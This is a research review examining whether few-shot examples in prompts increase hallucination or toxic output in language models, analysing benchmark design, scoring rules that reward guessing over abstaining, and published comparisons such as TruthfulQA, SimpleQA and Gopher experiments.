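# Few-shot prompting, hallucination and toxic output: what the evidence shows and which remedies work

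## What is being compared: prompts with and without examples

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what follows the text so far. The text a user supplies is the prompt. In-context learning means that a model picks up a task from material in its prompt, without any change to its weights, which are the numbers set during training. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples, called demonstrations, before the real question. Each demonstration consists of an input and its output. Zero-shot prompting uses no demonstrations, and "k-shot" prompting uses k of them.

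Examples in the prompt often raise the share of questions a model gets right. That increase doesn't show whether they also make the model state more falsehoods or write more insults and threats. A model that leaves fewer questions unanswered can give both more right answers and more wrong ones.

A zero-shot prompt for a geography question might read:

> Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer:

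The two-shot version puts two solved questions in front of the same words:

> Question: What is the capital of Canada? Answer: Ottawa. Question: What is the capital of Brazil? Answer: Brasília. Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer:

Neither demonstration contains the answer to the last question. They show that each question is followed by a city's name and nothing else. They also show that the questioner wants the seat of government, since neither Ottawa nor Brasília is the largest city in its country. The model has to supply "Canberra" from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall from training without a source in the prompt. In their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe demonstrations as a pattern from inputs to outputs that the model attempts to follow. They illustrate the limit with a model whose training included no Inuktitut,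 which will translate the language poorly under any prompt.

Few-shot prompting in this form comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI had already used prompts to specify tasks in its work on GPT-2, but the GPT-3 team also varied the number of demonstrations. They ran each task with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as fitted into the model's window of 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words), typically 10 to 100, which they called few-shot. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 71.2% with few-shot prompts. It rose more on two other question sets, from 14.6% to 29.9% on Natural Questions and from 14.4% to 41.5% on WebQuestions.

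GPT-3 is very unlikely to have learned that many facts from a few dozen unrelated questions. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, differed from GPT-3's training text, and demonstrations can show the model what style to use. Their figures also cover only right answers. The other responses on WebQuestions, 85.6% without demonstrations and 58.5% with them, can include false answers, true answers in a form that the scoring rejects, and text that doesn't answer the question. We therefore can't tell from the accuracy how many falsehoods GPT-3 produced in either condition.

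The meaning of "in-context learning" varies. Brown and colleagues use the term even when the prompt contains only an instruction and no examples, and they left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use the term only for cases where a model appears to learn a new task from the prompt.

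### False, unfaithful, toxic and harmful text

A factual error is a fluent statement that is false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn. The prompt contained no examples, so errors of this kind do not depend on them. Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on errors for arbitrary facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The zero-shot error rate, against which prompts with examples are compared, may therefore already be substantial.

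A model's output is unfaithful when it does not match a source supplied in the prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the agency approved it in 2019. An unfaithful statement can still be true. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and a user who asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" would be unfaithful even though the Olympics did take place there.

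*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses "hallucination" in a wide sense that covers both faults. Bang and colleagues define it as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its prompt. Suppose a model whose training stopped in September 2023 still names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics. Under their definition, the answer is out of date but not a hallucination. In the wide sense it is a hallucination, because it is false. Such differences affect published numbers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that a comparison across hallucination benchmarks "partly compares definitions rather than methods".

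Toxic output is text that human raters or an automatic classifier judge to be rude, hateful or threatening. The most common classifier in this literature is Perspective API, which was built to moderate online comments. According to *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), its definition of toxicity is a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive someone out of a discussion. A correct answer can also be toxic, such as "Canberra, as any idiot knows" in reply to a question about Australia's capital.

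Harmful output is dangerous or malicious advice or statements, and it can be politely worded, as in courteous instructions for making a bomb. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, consistently gave low scores to answers from two small models, Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-13B, on terrorism and organised crime, and on drugs and weapons, even though human raters, a purpose-built moderation model and GPT-4 all agreed that the answers were harmful. On sexual topics, the classifier flagged answers whether or not they were appropriate. A study that finds no rise in toxicity scores may therefore have missed a rise in dangerous advice.

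Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known, as in "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty, refusals on grounds of harm, and partial cases, such as when a model says it cannot answer and then offers a possible answer anyway. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, also counts pointing out a fault in the question as abstention. It does not count a direct answer, without caveats, to the question as written.

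### Where the broad claim appears

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2024) open *Securing Reliability*, a short overview of ways to make in-context learning more dependable, by stating that it "encounters issues such as toxicity, hallucination, disparity, adversarial vulnerability, and inconsistency". The overview does not test whether examples in the prompt cause toxic or false text, though that statement could easily be read as saying they do. It sorts remedies into refining prompts, reducing bias between demographic groups, resisting attacks, and detecting and correcting failures.

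Huang and colleagues discuss toxicity in connection with biased training data and with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They discuss detecting hallucination from a model's internal activity and provoking it by altering the evidence that accompanies a question. They don't report how often either problem occurs under zero-shot and few-shot prompts. They also count zero-shot prompting as in-context learning, so what they call a problem of in-context learning may arise with no demonstrations in the prompt.

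*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), an article on hallucination and regulation, makes the opposite claim, that zero-shot use can make hallucination more likely because the model has to fall back on general patterns from its training. But the article uses "zero-shot" to mean that the model has no specific training dataset for the task, not that the prompt has no demonstrations. For this claim it cites work by Kojima and colleagues, which, according to Xiao and Zhu's summary, found better performance on reasoning tasks when the prompt ends with "Let's think step by step". That result is about how to word a prompt and doesn't show how examples affect falsehoods.

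One remedy on Huang and colleagues' list is calibration, a word with two meanings in this field. They use it to mean label-bias correction. A prompt can make a few-shot classifier favor some labels, for instance through the format or order of its examples, and label-bias correction adjusts the classifier's scores to remove that preference. Wen and colleagues use the word to mean confidence calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a model is well calibrated in this sense, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

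### Three comparisons under one phrase

"In-context learning increases hallucination" can mean three different things, and testing each takes a different experiment.

The claim that few-shot prompting increases hallucination can mean that accurate examples produce more false statements than no examples. The test compares the question about Australia on its own with the version that begins with the Ottawa and Brasília examples. Anyone deciding whether to add accurate examples to a prompt needs this result.

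Another reading is that false or harmful examples lead to worse output than accurate ones. If a prompt about capitals lists Toronto instead of Ottawa and São Paulo instead of Brasília, the answer in its examples is always the country's largest city. A model that then answers "Sydney" for Australia gets the capital wrong but continues the prompt sensibly, so the experiment measures how closely the model follows bad examples. The result matters where examples come from strangers or unchecked data, but it is not evidence against using correct ones.

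The claim may instead be about the role a text plays in the prompt. The same sentences can serve as demonstrations, which show how to respond, or as a document, which provides evidence for the response. This role affects how answers should be scored. If the prompt contains the Mars document and asks what it states, "Mars" is the faithful answer and "Paris" is the true one. Bang and colleagues note that which answer is preferable depends on the application. If the line about Mars is instead the answer in a demonstration, and the real question is about another event, the prompt contains no source to be faithful to, so the answer can only be scored for truth. An experimenter who scores the document condition for faithfulness and the demonstration condition for truth has compared two different things.

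Each of these tests must change only one thing. The model version and the test questions must stay the same, and no test question may appear among the demonstrations. A test of whether the demonstrations' truth matters should change only their answers, keeping their number, order and questions the same. A test of whether their role matters should keep their wording and change only the label around it.

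Prompts with and without examples can also differ in answer format. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot and 86.4% few-shot, but only the few-shot prompts marked the missing word with a blank. The ten-point gain therefore combines the effects of the examples and the blank. With a single demonstration the score fell to 72.5%, so even the direction of the effect depended on the number of examples. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) controls for format better. Both conditions use the same base prompt, which specifies the form of the answer, and the few-shot condition adds a fixed set of 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, far more than "few" suggests.

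Decoding, the rule for choosing each next token from the model's probabilities, also has to stay constant. If the rule is partly random, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs, as it did with Kalai's three birthdays. With only one run per question, the experimenter may mistake chance for an effect.

Whether examples appear to help can depend on whether the model may decline to answer. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. Without examples, it answers 50 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 30. With examples that all contain a confident answer, it declines none, and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but the number of wrong answers doubles, and the error rate among attempted questions rises from 29% to 40%. A benchmark that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else would record only the improvement. Kalai and colleagues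 argue that such scoring, which most benchmarks use, rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. Some prompts don't allow abstention at all. One task in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation*, for example, allowed only "True" or "False". A fair comparison gives the model the same permission to decline in both conditions and reports right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

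GPT-3 in 2020 was a base model, trained only to continue text, and a base model often needs examples just to produce something a grader can recognise as an answer. Nothing in its training marks a question as a request, so "What is the capital of Australia?" could reasonably be followed by a second quiz question or a paragraph about Australian history. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, since even a person may be unable to tell what form of answer the task requires. They explained the LAMBADA result in the same way: without examples, a language model cannot tell that the passage should end after one word, so it gives some of its probability to longer continuations that are equally good English.

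An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow instructions and refuse some requests, which removes much of the need for examples in the prompt. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes early evidence from Wei and colleagues, whose instruction-tuned 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 in over 80% of evaluations when neither was given examples. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that training on human judgements of a model's answers (RLHF) also strengthens zero-shot (example-free) performance in particular.

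The same two demonstrations can therefore affect base models and instruction-tuned models differently. They may get a base model to answer instead of ramble, which can increase the number of both right and wrong statements. An instruction-tuned model already answers in a usable form and may already decline some questions, so the demonstrations have less room to improve its format and more room to change how often it declines. An effect found in the 2020 GPT-3 may be smaller, absent or reversed in a current chat assistant, and the only way to find out is to test that assistant.

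## How false and toxic output are measured

A benchmark score depends on the prompt as well as on the model and the questions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a large comparison of models, defines an evaluation run by its scenario, its metrics, and the model together with an "adaptation" process, which includes prompting. Two laboratories can therefore publish different scores for the same model on the same questions because only one put examples in the prompt, or because they count "I don't know" differently.

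### TruthfulQA and its trivia examples

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. People often write that it brings seven years of bad luck, so a model trained to continue human text may write the same. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, a false statement that the training text makes likely.

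For TruthfulQA, the researchers rated each answer themselves, without knowing which model or prompt had produced it. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, and informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raises. A model that replied "I have no comment" to all 817 questions would score 100% for truthfulness but almost nothing for informativeness. A person with internet access answered 250 of the questions; 94% of those answers were true, and 87% were both true and informative.

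Lin and colleagues describe the test as zero-shot, by which they mean that no TruthfulQA question appears in the prompt. Their default prompt nevertheless contains six worked questions and answers, so by the usual definition it is a six-shot prompt. Five are ordinary general knowledge, such as where the 1992 Olympics took place. The other asks for the square root of banana and answers "I have no comment". They also tried other prompts on the largest GPT-3:

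| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the question | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Default: six trivia examples | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Helpful: instructions and the same six examples | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Chat: the start of an online conversation | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Long-form: the start of a blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| Harmful: three examples in the voice of a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

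GPT-3 was truthful less often with the default prompt's six accurate trivia examples than with no prompt. This is weaker evidence that examples increase falsehoods than it seems, because the choice of questions favored that result. For 437 of the 817 questions, Lin and colleagues first tried candidates on GPT-3 with the default prompt and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. They wrote the other 380 without this filter. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average truth score over all questions was 0.275 with no prompt and 0.209 with the default prompt. On the unfiltered questions, the scores were 0.315 and 0.284. This gap is about half as large, equivalent to a dozen questions out of 380, and may be due to chance.

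The default and helpful prompts contain the same examples, so differences in their results come from the instructions. The helpful prompt describes a professor who must take each question literally, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With it, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The other 37% of answers were truthful but uninformative, such as "I have no comment". The share of false answers was 38 percentage points lower than with the default prompt, but the share of truthful and informative answers was only 3 points higher. The instructions mostly led GPT-3 to replace false answers with non-answers, which helps someone who wants to avoid being misled.

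Model size had a similar effect on the truth score. Under the default prompt, the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, was truthful on 37.0% of questions, compared with 20.4% for the largest. But only 72.7% of its answers were informative, compared with 97.6% for the largest, and fewer were both true and informative. Part of its higher truth score came from answers that did not address the question.

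In a footnote, Lin and colleagues warn that they did not design TruthfulQA for few-shot use, and that few-shot scores would probably overstate a model's truthfulness on real tasks. A likely reason is that demonstrations which each reject a popular belief hint that the next popular belief is probably wrong too, and ordinary questions come without that hint. HELM nevertheless ran the test with five demonstrations. *TRACESTEER* (2026), a study of ways to reduce hallucination, also has a prompting condition that uses TruthfulQA questions and their best reference answers as demonstrations. Such examples may help for reasons other than their content. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), they made the open model Qwen3 32B more honest mainly by filling up the context.

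TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, which measures how much probability a model gives to the true and false reference answers. *TriEval* (2026), a set of inexpensive safety tests, uses multiple choice because it gives a clear right-or-wrong signal. However, this format excludes the "no comment" replies that account for most of the helpful prompt's gain. Changing the prompt can therefore affect multiple-choice and written-answer scores differently.

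### Counting the questions a model declines

Suppose two systems are asked the same 100 questions. System A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. System B gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and declines to answer 30.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers out of all questions | 60% | 55% |
| Error rate: wrong answers out of all questions | 40% | 15% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60% | 79% (55 of 70) |
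| Right answers minus wrong answers | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong answers out of all questions not answered correctly | 100% | 33% (15 of 45) |

System A scores higher than system B on accuracy but worse on every other measure. Its users read 40 false answers, while system B's users read 15. Many well-known benchmarks would still rank system A first. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, four tests that dominate model rankings, give no credit for declining to answer.

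SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, records abstentions separately. It consists of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts, and a grading model marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions, so it falls closer to the lower of the two. System A would score 60 and system B about 65.

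In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that the original SimpleQA had wrong reference answers and many near-duplicate questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed duplicates, balanced the topics, reconciled conflicting sources and kept 1,000 questions. They ran the models without search tools because a model that can search answers nearly every question correctly, and the test then no longer measures its recall.

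A model can still get a higher F1 score than another while making many more false statements. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 55.6 and Claude Opus 4 had 28.3. Gemini attempted almost every question and got about 44% of them wrong. Claude attempted only 35.5% and got about 16% of all questions wrong. The two were about equally accurate on the questions they answered, at 55.9% and 54.1%, so Gemini's higher F1 score came from answering more questions.

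*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer match to systems A and B. This suite from Google includes a test of 2,104 factual questions, answered without search, which ranks models mainly by accuracy. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% correctly and declined 1.9%, while GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly and declined 13.3%. The older model, o3, ranks slightly higher on accuracy, but it gave wrong answers to about 41% of the questions, compared with about 31% for GPT-5.

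A scoring rule can make wrong answers cost something. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, do this for 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their index is

OI = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

where *c* counts correct answers, *i* incorrect ones, *p* partially correct ones and *a* abstentions. The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels a right one, and an abstention adds nothing.

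The size of the penalty for a wrong answer determines when guessing raises a model's expected score. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and an abstention earns 0, a model with probability *q* of being right can expect *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) points from answering. This is positive when *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With *k* = 1, as in AA-Omniscience, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could use *k* = 0.5, which would lower the threshold to one in three. They acknowledge that under the present rule a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

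Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", the last measure in the table above. It is easy to misread because it gives wrong answers as a share of only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or about half of all questions.

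A model can have a low hallucination rate because it often declines to answer. In the previous edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. Under the measure's definition, that rate means that nearly all the responses it failed to get right were partial answers or refusals.

In 2025 only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, reports much higher scores in its October 2026 edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This edition dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the previous one, so easier questions don't explain the rise.

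Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Since the index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, its score of 46 means it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which together with its score implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. The two models differ in much the same way as systems A and B. Someone who chooses an assistant by accuracy alone may therefore get four times as many false answers.

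These levels do not show the effect of few-shot examples, because the prompt that Jackson and colleagues published contains none. It tells a model to answer briefly and to admit when it doesn't know, since that is better than a wrong answer.

A penalty for wrong answers also doesn't show whether a model declined the right questions. *Know2Guess* (2026) separates questions that a model should answer from questions it should decline. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, declined every question it should have, but also 36% of the questions it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined. A prompt that made Llama more like Qwen would lead it to give fewer false answers but also fewer correct ones.

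### Long answers, old questions and fallible judges

A biography or an explanation can contain both true and false statements, so marking the whole text right or wrong is a poor measure. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a long text into single facts and reports the share that a reference source such as Wikipedia supports. A biography with 15 of its 20 facts supported scores 75%, while one with only four facts, all supported, scores 100%. If short demonstrations lead a model to write shorter answers, this score can rise even though the model's knowledge has not changed.

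Cheng and colleagues address that problem in a test about images by checking both whether a response covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts any known fact. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of responses and covered the essential facts in 59.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided contradictions in 58.8% and covered the essential facts in 67.7%. Reporting both figures shows when a model avoids errors by leaving things out.

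Contamination occurs when test questions and their answers enter a model's training text. The model may then repeat memorised answers, so its score no longer indicates how it would handle new questions. TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, and Haas and colleagues say that current models do too well on it for the scores to separate them. Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of their questions to limit contamination. In the October 2026 edition, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than the private ones, so there is no general sign that models have memorised the published part.

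Test makers also introduce bias when they keep the questions that particular models get wrong, as Lin and colleagues did with GPT-3. Haas and colleagues favored questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all missed. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on their verified version of SimpleQA than on the original, and this selection may account for part of the drop. Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem in their test without search. They kept questions that five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had all missed, and then ranked only proprietary models. But for a separate test with web search, they dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and they ranked that model too.

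Most of these tests now use a language model as the judge, and its errors can depend on the prompt under study. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to predict their own ratings. In validation it agreed with them on 96% of answers from the largest GPT-3 under the default prompt, but on only 80% under the long-form prompt, because it handled longer answers poorly. Human raters found 20.4% of the default answers and 35.7% of the long-form answers truthful. GPT-judge's figures were 20.6% and 40.5%, so relying on it alone would overstate the long-form prompt's improvement as 20 points instead of 15. Demonstrations also often change the length and style of answers, so the judge's errors could distort comparisons of zero-shot and few-shot prompts in the same way.

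Graders make errors on short answers too. When asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, one model answered 8,333. The reference answer was 8,282, so SimpleQA's original grader marked the response incorrect. Haas and colleagues accepted any number from 8,199 to 8,365, so their grader marked it correct. They also told the grader to treat a response as not attempted if it lists several candidates without choosing one. Without this rule, a model could get credit for listing every plausible answer.

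In Cheng and colleagues' image test, human annotators agreed with only about 63% of the contradictions the automatic judge flagged. When a prompt change shifts a score by two or three points, researchers need to check a sample of the graded answers by hand before attributing the shift to the model.

### Toxicity over repeated samples

RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset from 2020, contains the openings of sentences from the web. A model continues each opening, and Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, scores the continuation from 0 to 1. The score estimates how likely the text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is.

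A model can continue the same prompt in many ways, so researchers usually sample 25 continuations of each prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or more. For example, if the highest scores for two prompts were 0.9 and 0.3, expected maximum toxicity would be 0.6 and toxicity probability would be 50%.

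Both measures depend on the worst of many continuations, so they can look alarming even when toxic text is rare. Suppose that 1% of a model's continuations are toxic, independently of one another and equally often for every prompt. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. With 100 continuations per prompt, it would be about 63% for the same model.

If the same 1% comes from one prompt in every hundred that always leads to toxic text, while the other 99 never do, toxicity probability is only 1%, however many samples the experimenter draws. When a study reports that examples in the prompt raised toxicity probability, the model may have produced more toxic text overall, or the same amount spread over more prompts. Comparing the share of toxic continuations with and without the examples distinguishes the two cases, provided that both conditions use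 the same number of samples.

Sentence-completion tests suit base models better than chat assistants, whose users mostly make requests. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) therefore scored the toxicity of 52,002 GPT-4 responses to everyday instructions, such as requests for information, translations or stories. The average score was 0.027, and only 13 responses exceeded 0.5, about one in 4,000. Creative writing averaged 0.036 and information requests 0.023.

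Those averages depend heavily on what people ask for. One of the 13 responses answered the request "Generate an insult using alliteration". Zhang and colleagues wrote 20 more requests like it, and the average score rose to 0.478. Another of the 13 answered a request for a word to replace "stupid". The exchange was harmless, but the classifier flagged the response for its vocabulary. Few-shot prompts can cause the same kind of false positive, for instance if the task is to identify bullying and the model quotes the offending words.

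Zhang and colleagues also translated their ten most toxic requests into other languages, and average toxicity scores ranged from 0.212 for Czech to 0.456 for German. Ten requests are too few to rank languages. Part of the spread may also come from the classifier, which may not score Czech and German equally strictly. All these results describe versions of ChatGPT from early 2023 and can't be used as estimates for the assistants of 2026.

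Toxicity scores from different years are hard to compare because Perspective API is an online service whose operator updates the classifier. After an update, the same sentence can receive a different score. A new model may therefore appear less toxic than an old one only because the old model's published score came from an earlier classifier. To compare them fairly, a researcher has to keep the old model's output and rescore it alongside the new model's.

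## Controlled comparisons: accurate examples and factual errors

Many published studies vary the number or choice of accurate examples and keep the rest of the test fixed, but most report only how often the model answered correctly.

### GPT-3 and Gopher

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with zero, one and many demonstrations. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, repeated part of that comparison. GPT-3 and Gopher are both base models. The table gives the share of questions each answered correctly.

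| Test | Model | No demonstrations | One | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | GPT-3 | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Natural Questions | GPT-3 | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |
| Natural Questions | Gopher | 10.1% | 20.1% | 28.2% |
| WebQuestions | GPT-3 | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| OpenBookQA (multiple choice) | GPT-3 | 57.6% | 58.8% | 65.4% |
| ARC Challenge (multiple choice) | GPT-3 | 51.4% | 53.2% | 51.5% |

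On Natural Questions, the first demonstration raised Gopher's score by 10 points, the next four added 4.4, and the following 59 added only 3.7. This pattern is expected if demonstrations mostly show the form of the answer. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, lists the possible answers, so demonstrations could add little information about their form, and they barely changed GPT-3's score. But form doesn't explain every gain, because OpenBookQA is also multiple choice and many demonstrations raised GPT-3's score on it by about 8 points.

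Whether these gains meant fewer falsehoods depends on the responses that were neither right nor wrong. Let *c* be the share of right answers, *w* the share of wrong ones, and *a* the share of non-answers, which include refusals and text that never addresses the question. The three add up to 1, so any change in wrong answers is

Δw = −Δc − Δa.

Demonstrations increase wrong answers if they reduce non-answers by more than they raise accuracy. GPT-3's accuracy rose by 6.9 points on TriviaQA and 27.1 points on WebQuestions. On either benchmark, GPT-3 gave more wrong answers with demonstrations than without if non-answers, such as rambling, fell by more than accuracy rose. Falls that large are conceivable for a base model, but the published accuracies don't show whether they occurred.

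In a multiple-choice test the model must choose an answer, so *a* is zero and each percentage point gained in accuracy lowers the error rate by one point. On ARC Challenge, GPT-3 chose a wrong option 48.6% of the time without demonstrations and 48.5% with many, so accurate examples had no noticeable effect on its error rate.

SQuAD 2.0, one of the reading tests given to GPT-3, includes questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer, and a model gets credit for leaving those unanswered. GPT-3's score rose from 59.5 with no demonstrations to 65.4 with one and 69.8 with many. The score covers both answerable and unanswerable questions, so the improvement could have come from either kind.

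The researchers also tested Gopher on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Each question had 2 to 13 options, and random guessing would score 22.6%. They tried 0, 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations. Ten worked best, raising Gopher's accuracy from 29.5% to 43.7%. Two smaller models in the same family barely changed and stayed close to chance. The 7.1-billion-parameter model went from 23.0% to 22.9%, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model went from 21.7% to 22.0%.

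Lin and colleagues got the opposite result with GPT-3, which was truthful less often after six accurate trivia examples than after none. The two experiments differ in model, answer format and what the model could learn from the examples. Gopher's demonstrations were the first questions of TruthfulQA itself, so the model could pick up from them that popular beliefs would be wrong, which it could not do from Lin and colleagues' trivia. Knowing that a set of examples is accurate is therefore not enough to predict its effect.

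Even with ten demonstrations, Gopher was easy to mislead with a pattern. One question was what people speak in Austria, given that they speak French in France, English in England and Welsh in Wales. Gopher chose "In Austria, they speak Austrian". *Scaling Language Models* suggests that Gopher may have chosen this option because it fits the question's template better than the correct answer does.

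### Examples the model could and could not have answered

An accurate demonstration can still require information the model didn't learn in training. Suppose every example in a prompt correctly names the winner of an election held after the model's training ended. The model can't distinguish these names from invented ones, so it might learn to give any plausible name. Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*.

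The experiments used two models, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and GPT-3.5, and three datasets of questions with several right answers each. AmbigQA contains ambiguous questions, QAMPARI asks for lists whose items come from many different paragraphs, and QUEST, which is based on Wikipedia, asks for things that meet a combination of conditions. The models had to answer from memory.

Lee and colleagues sorted possible demonstrations by how well the model could answer their questions. They gave it each training question, preceded by the five most similar training questions with their answers, and scored the list of answers it produced. A question counted as unknown if nothing on the list was right, half-known if the score was about half, and known if the score was perfect. QUEST had too few questions with perfect scores, so there they used the highest-scoring ones. They also drew random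 sets, on which the models averaged about 0.18 out of 1. The demonstrations showed the correct answers in every condition, so the conditions differed only in how well the model could have produced those answers itself.

Demonstrations tend to help more when they resemble the test question, so known examples might do better merely because easy questions are also typical ones. To control for this, Lee and colleagues measured each candidate's average similarity to all the others and kept only those near the middle of the range. This left 999 candidates each for AmbigQA and QAMPARI, and 499 for QUEST. From these they drew five demonstrations per condition and used the same five for every test question. They usually averaged the results over four different draws.

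The table shows the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Demonstrations | AmbigQA, Llama 2 | AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | QAMPARI, Llama 2 | QAMPARI, GPT-3.5 | QUEST, Llama 2 | QUEST, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.0 | 20.0 | 10.3 | 15.0 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Unknown | 17.2 | 20.3 | 10.9 | 14.8 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Half-known | 18.5 | 21.6 | 11.3 | 15.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Known | 18.3 | 21.3 | 9.8 | 15.3 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

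Lee and colleagues state in their abstract that unknown examples reduce performance, "potentially as it encourages hallucination". The results above don't support such a definite claim. Known examples beat unknown ones in four columns and lost in two, and the gap was never more than 1.1 points. In the body of the paper, Lee and colleagues report no clear winner between the two. Half-known examples did best in all six columns, though usually by less than a point. On a more lenient score that gives credit for partly matching answers, they came first in only four of the six.

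The score, F1, doesn't measure the number of hallucinations either. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall, the share of the right answers that the model finds. If a question has four right answers, a model that lists two names, one of them right, has a precision of 50%, a recall of 25% and an F1 of 33. If it lists five names and gets two right, precision falls to 40%, but recall rises to 50% and F1 to 44. The second response scores higher even though it contains three false names instead of one.

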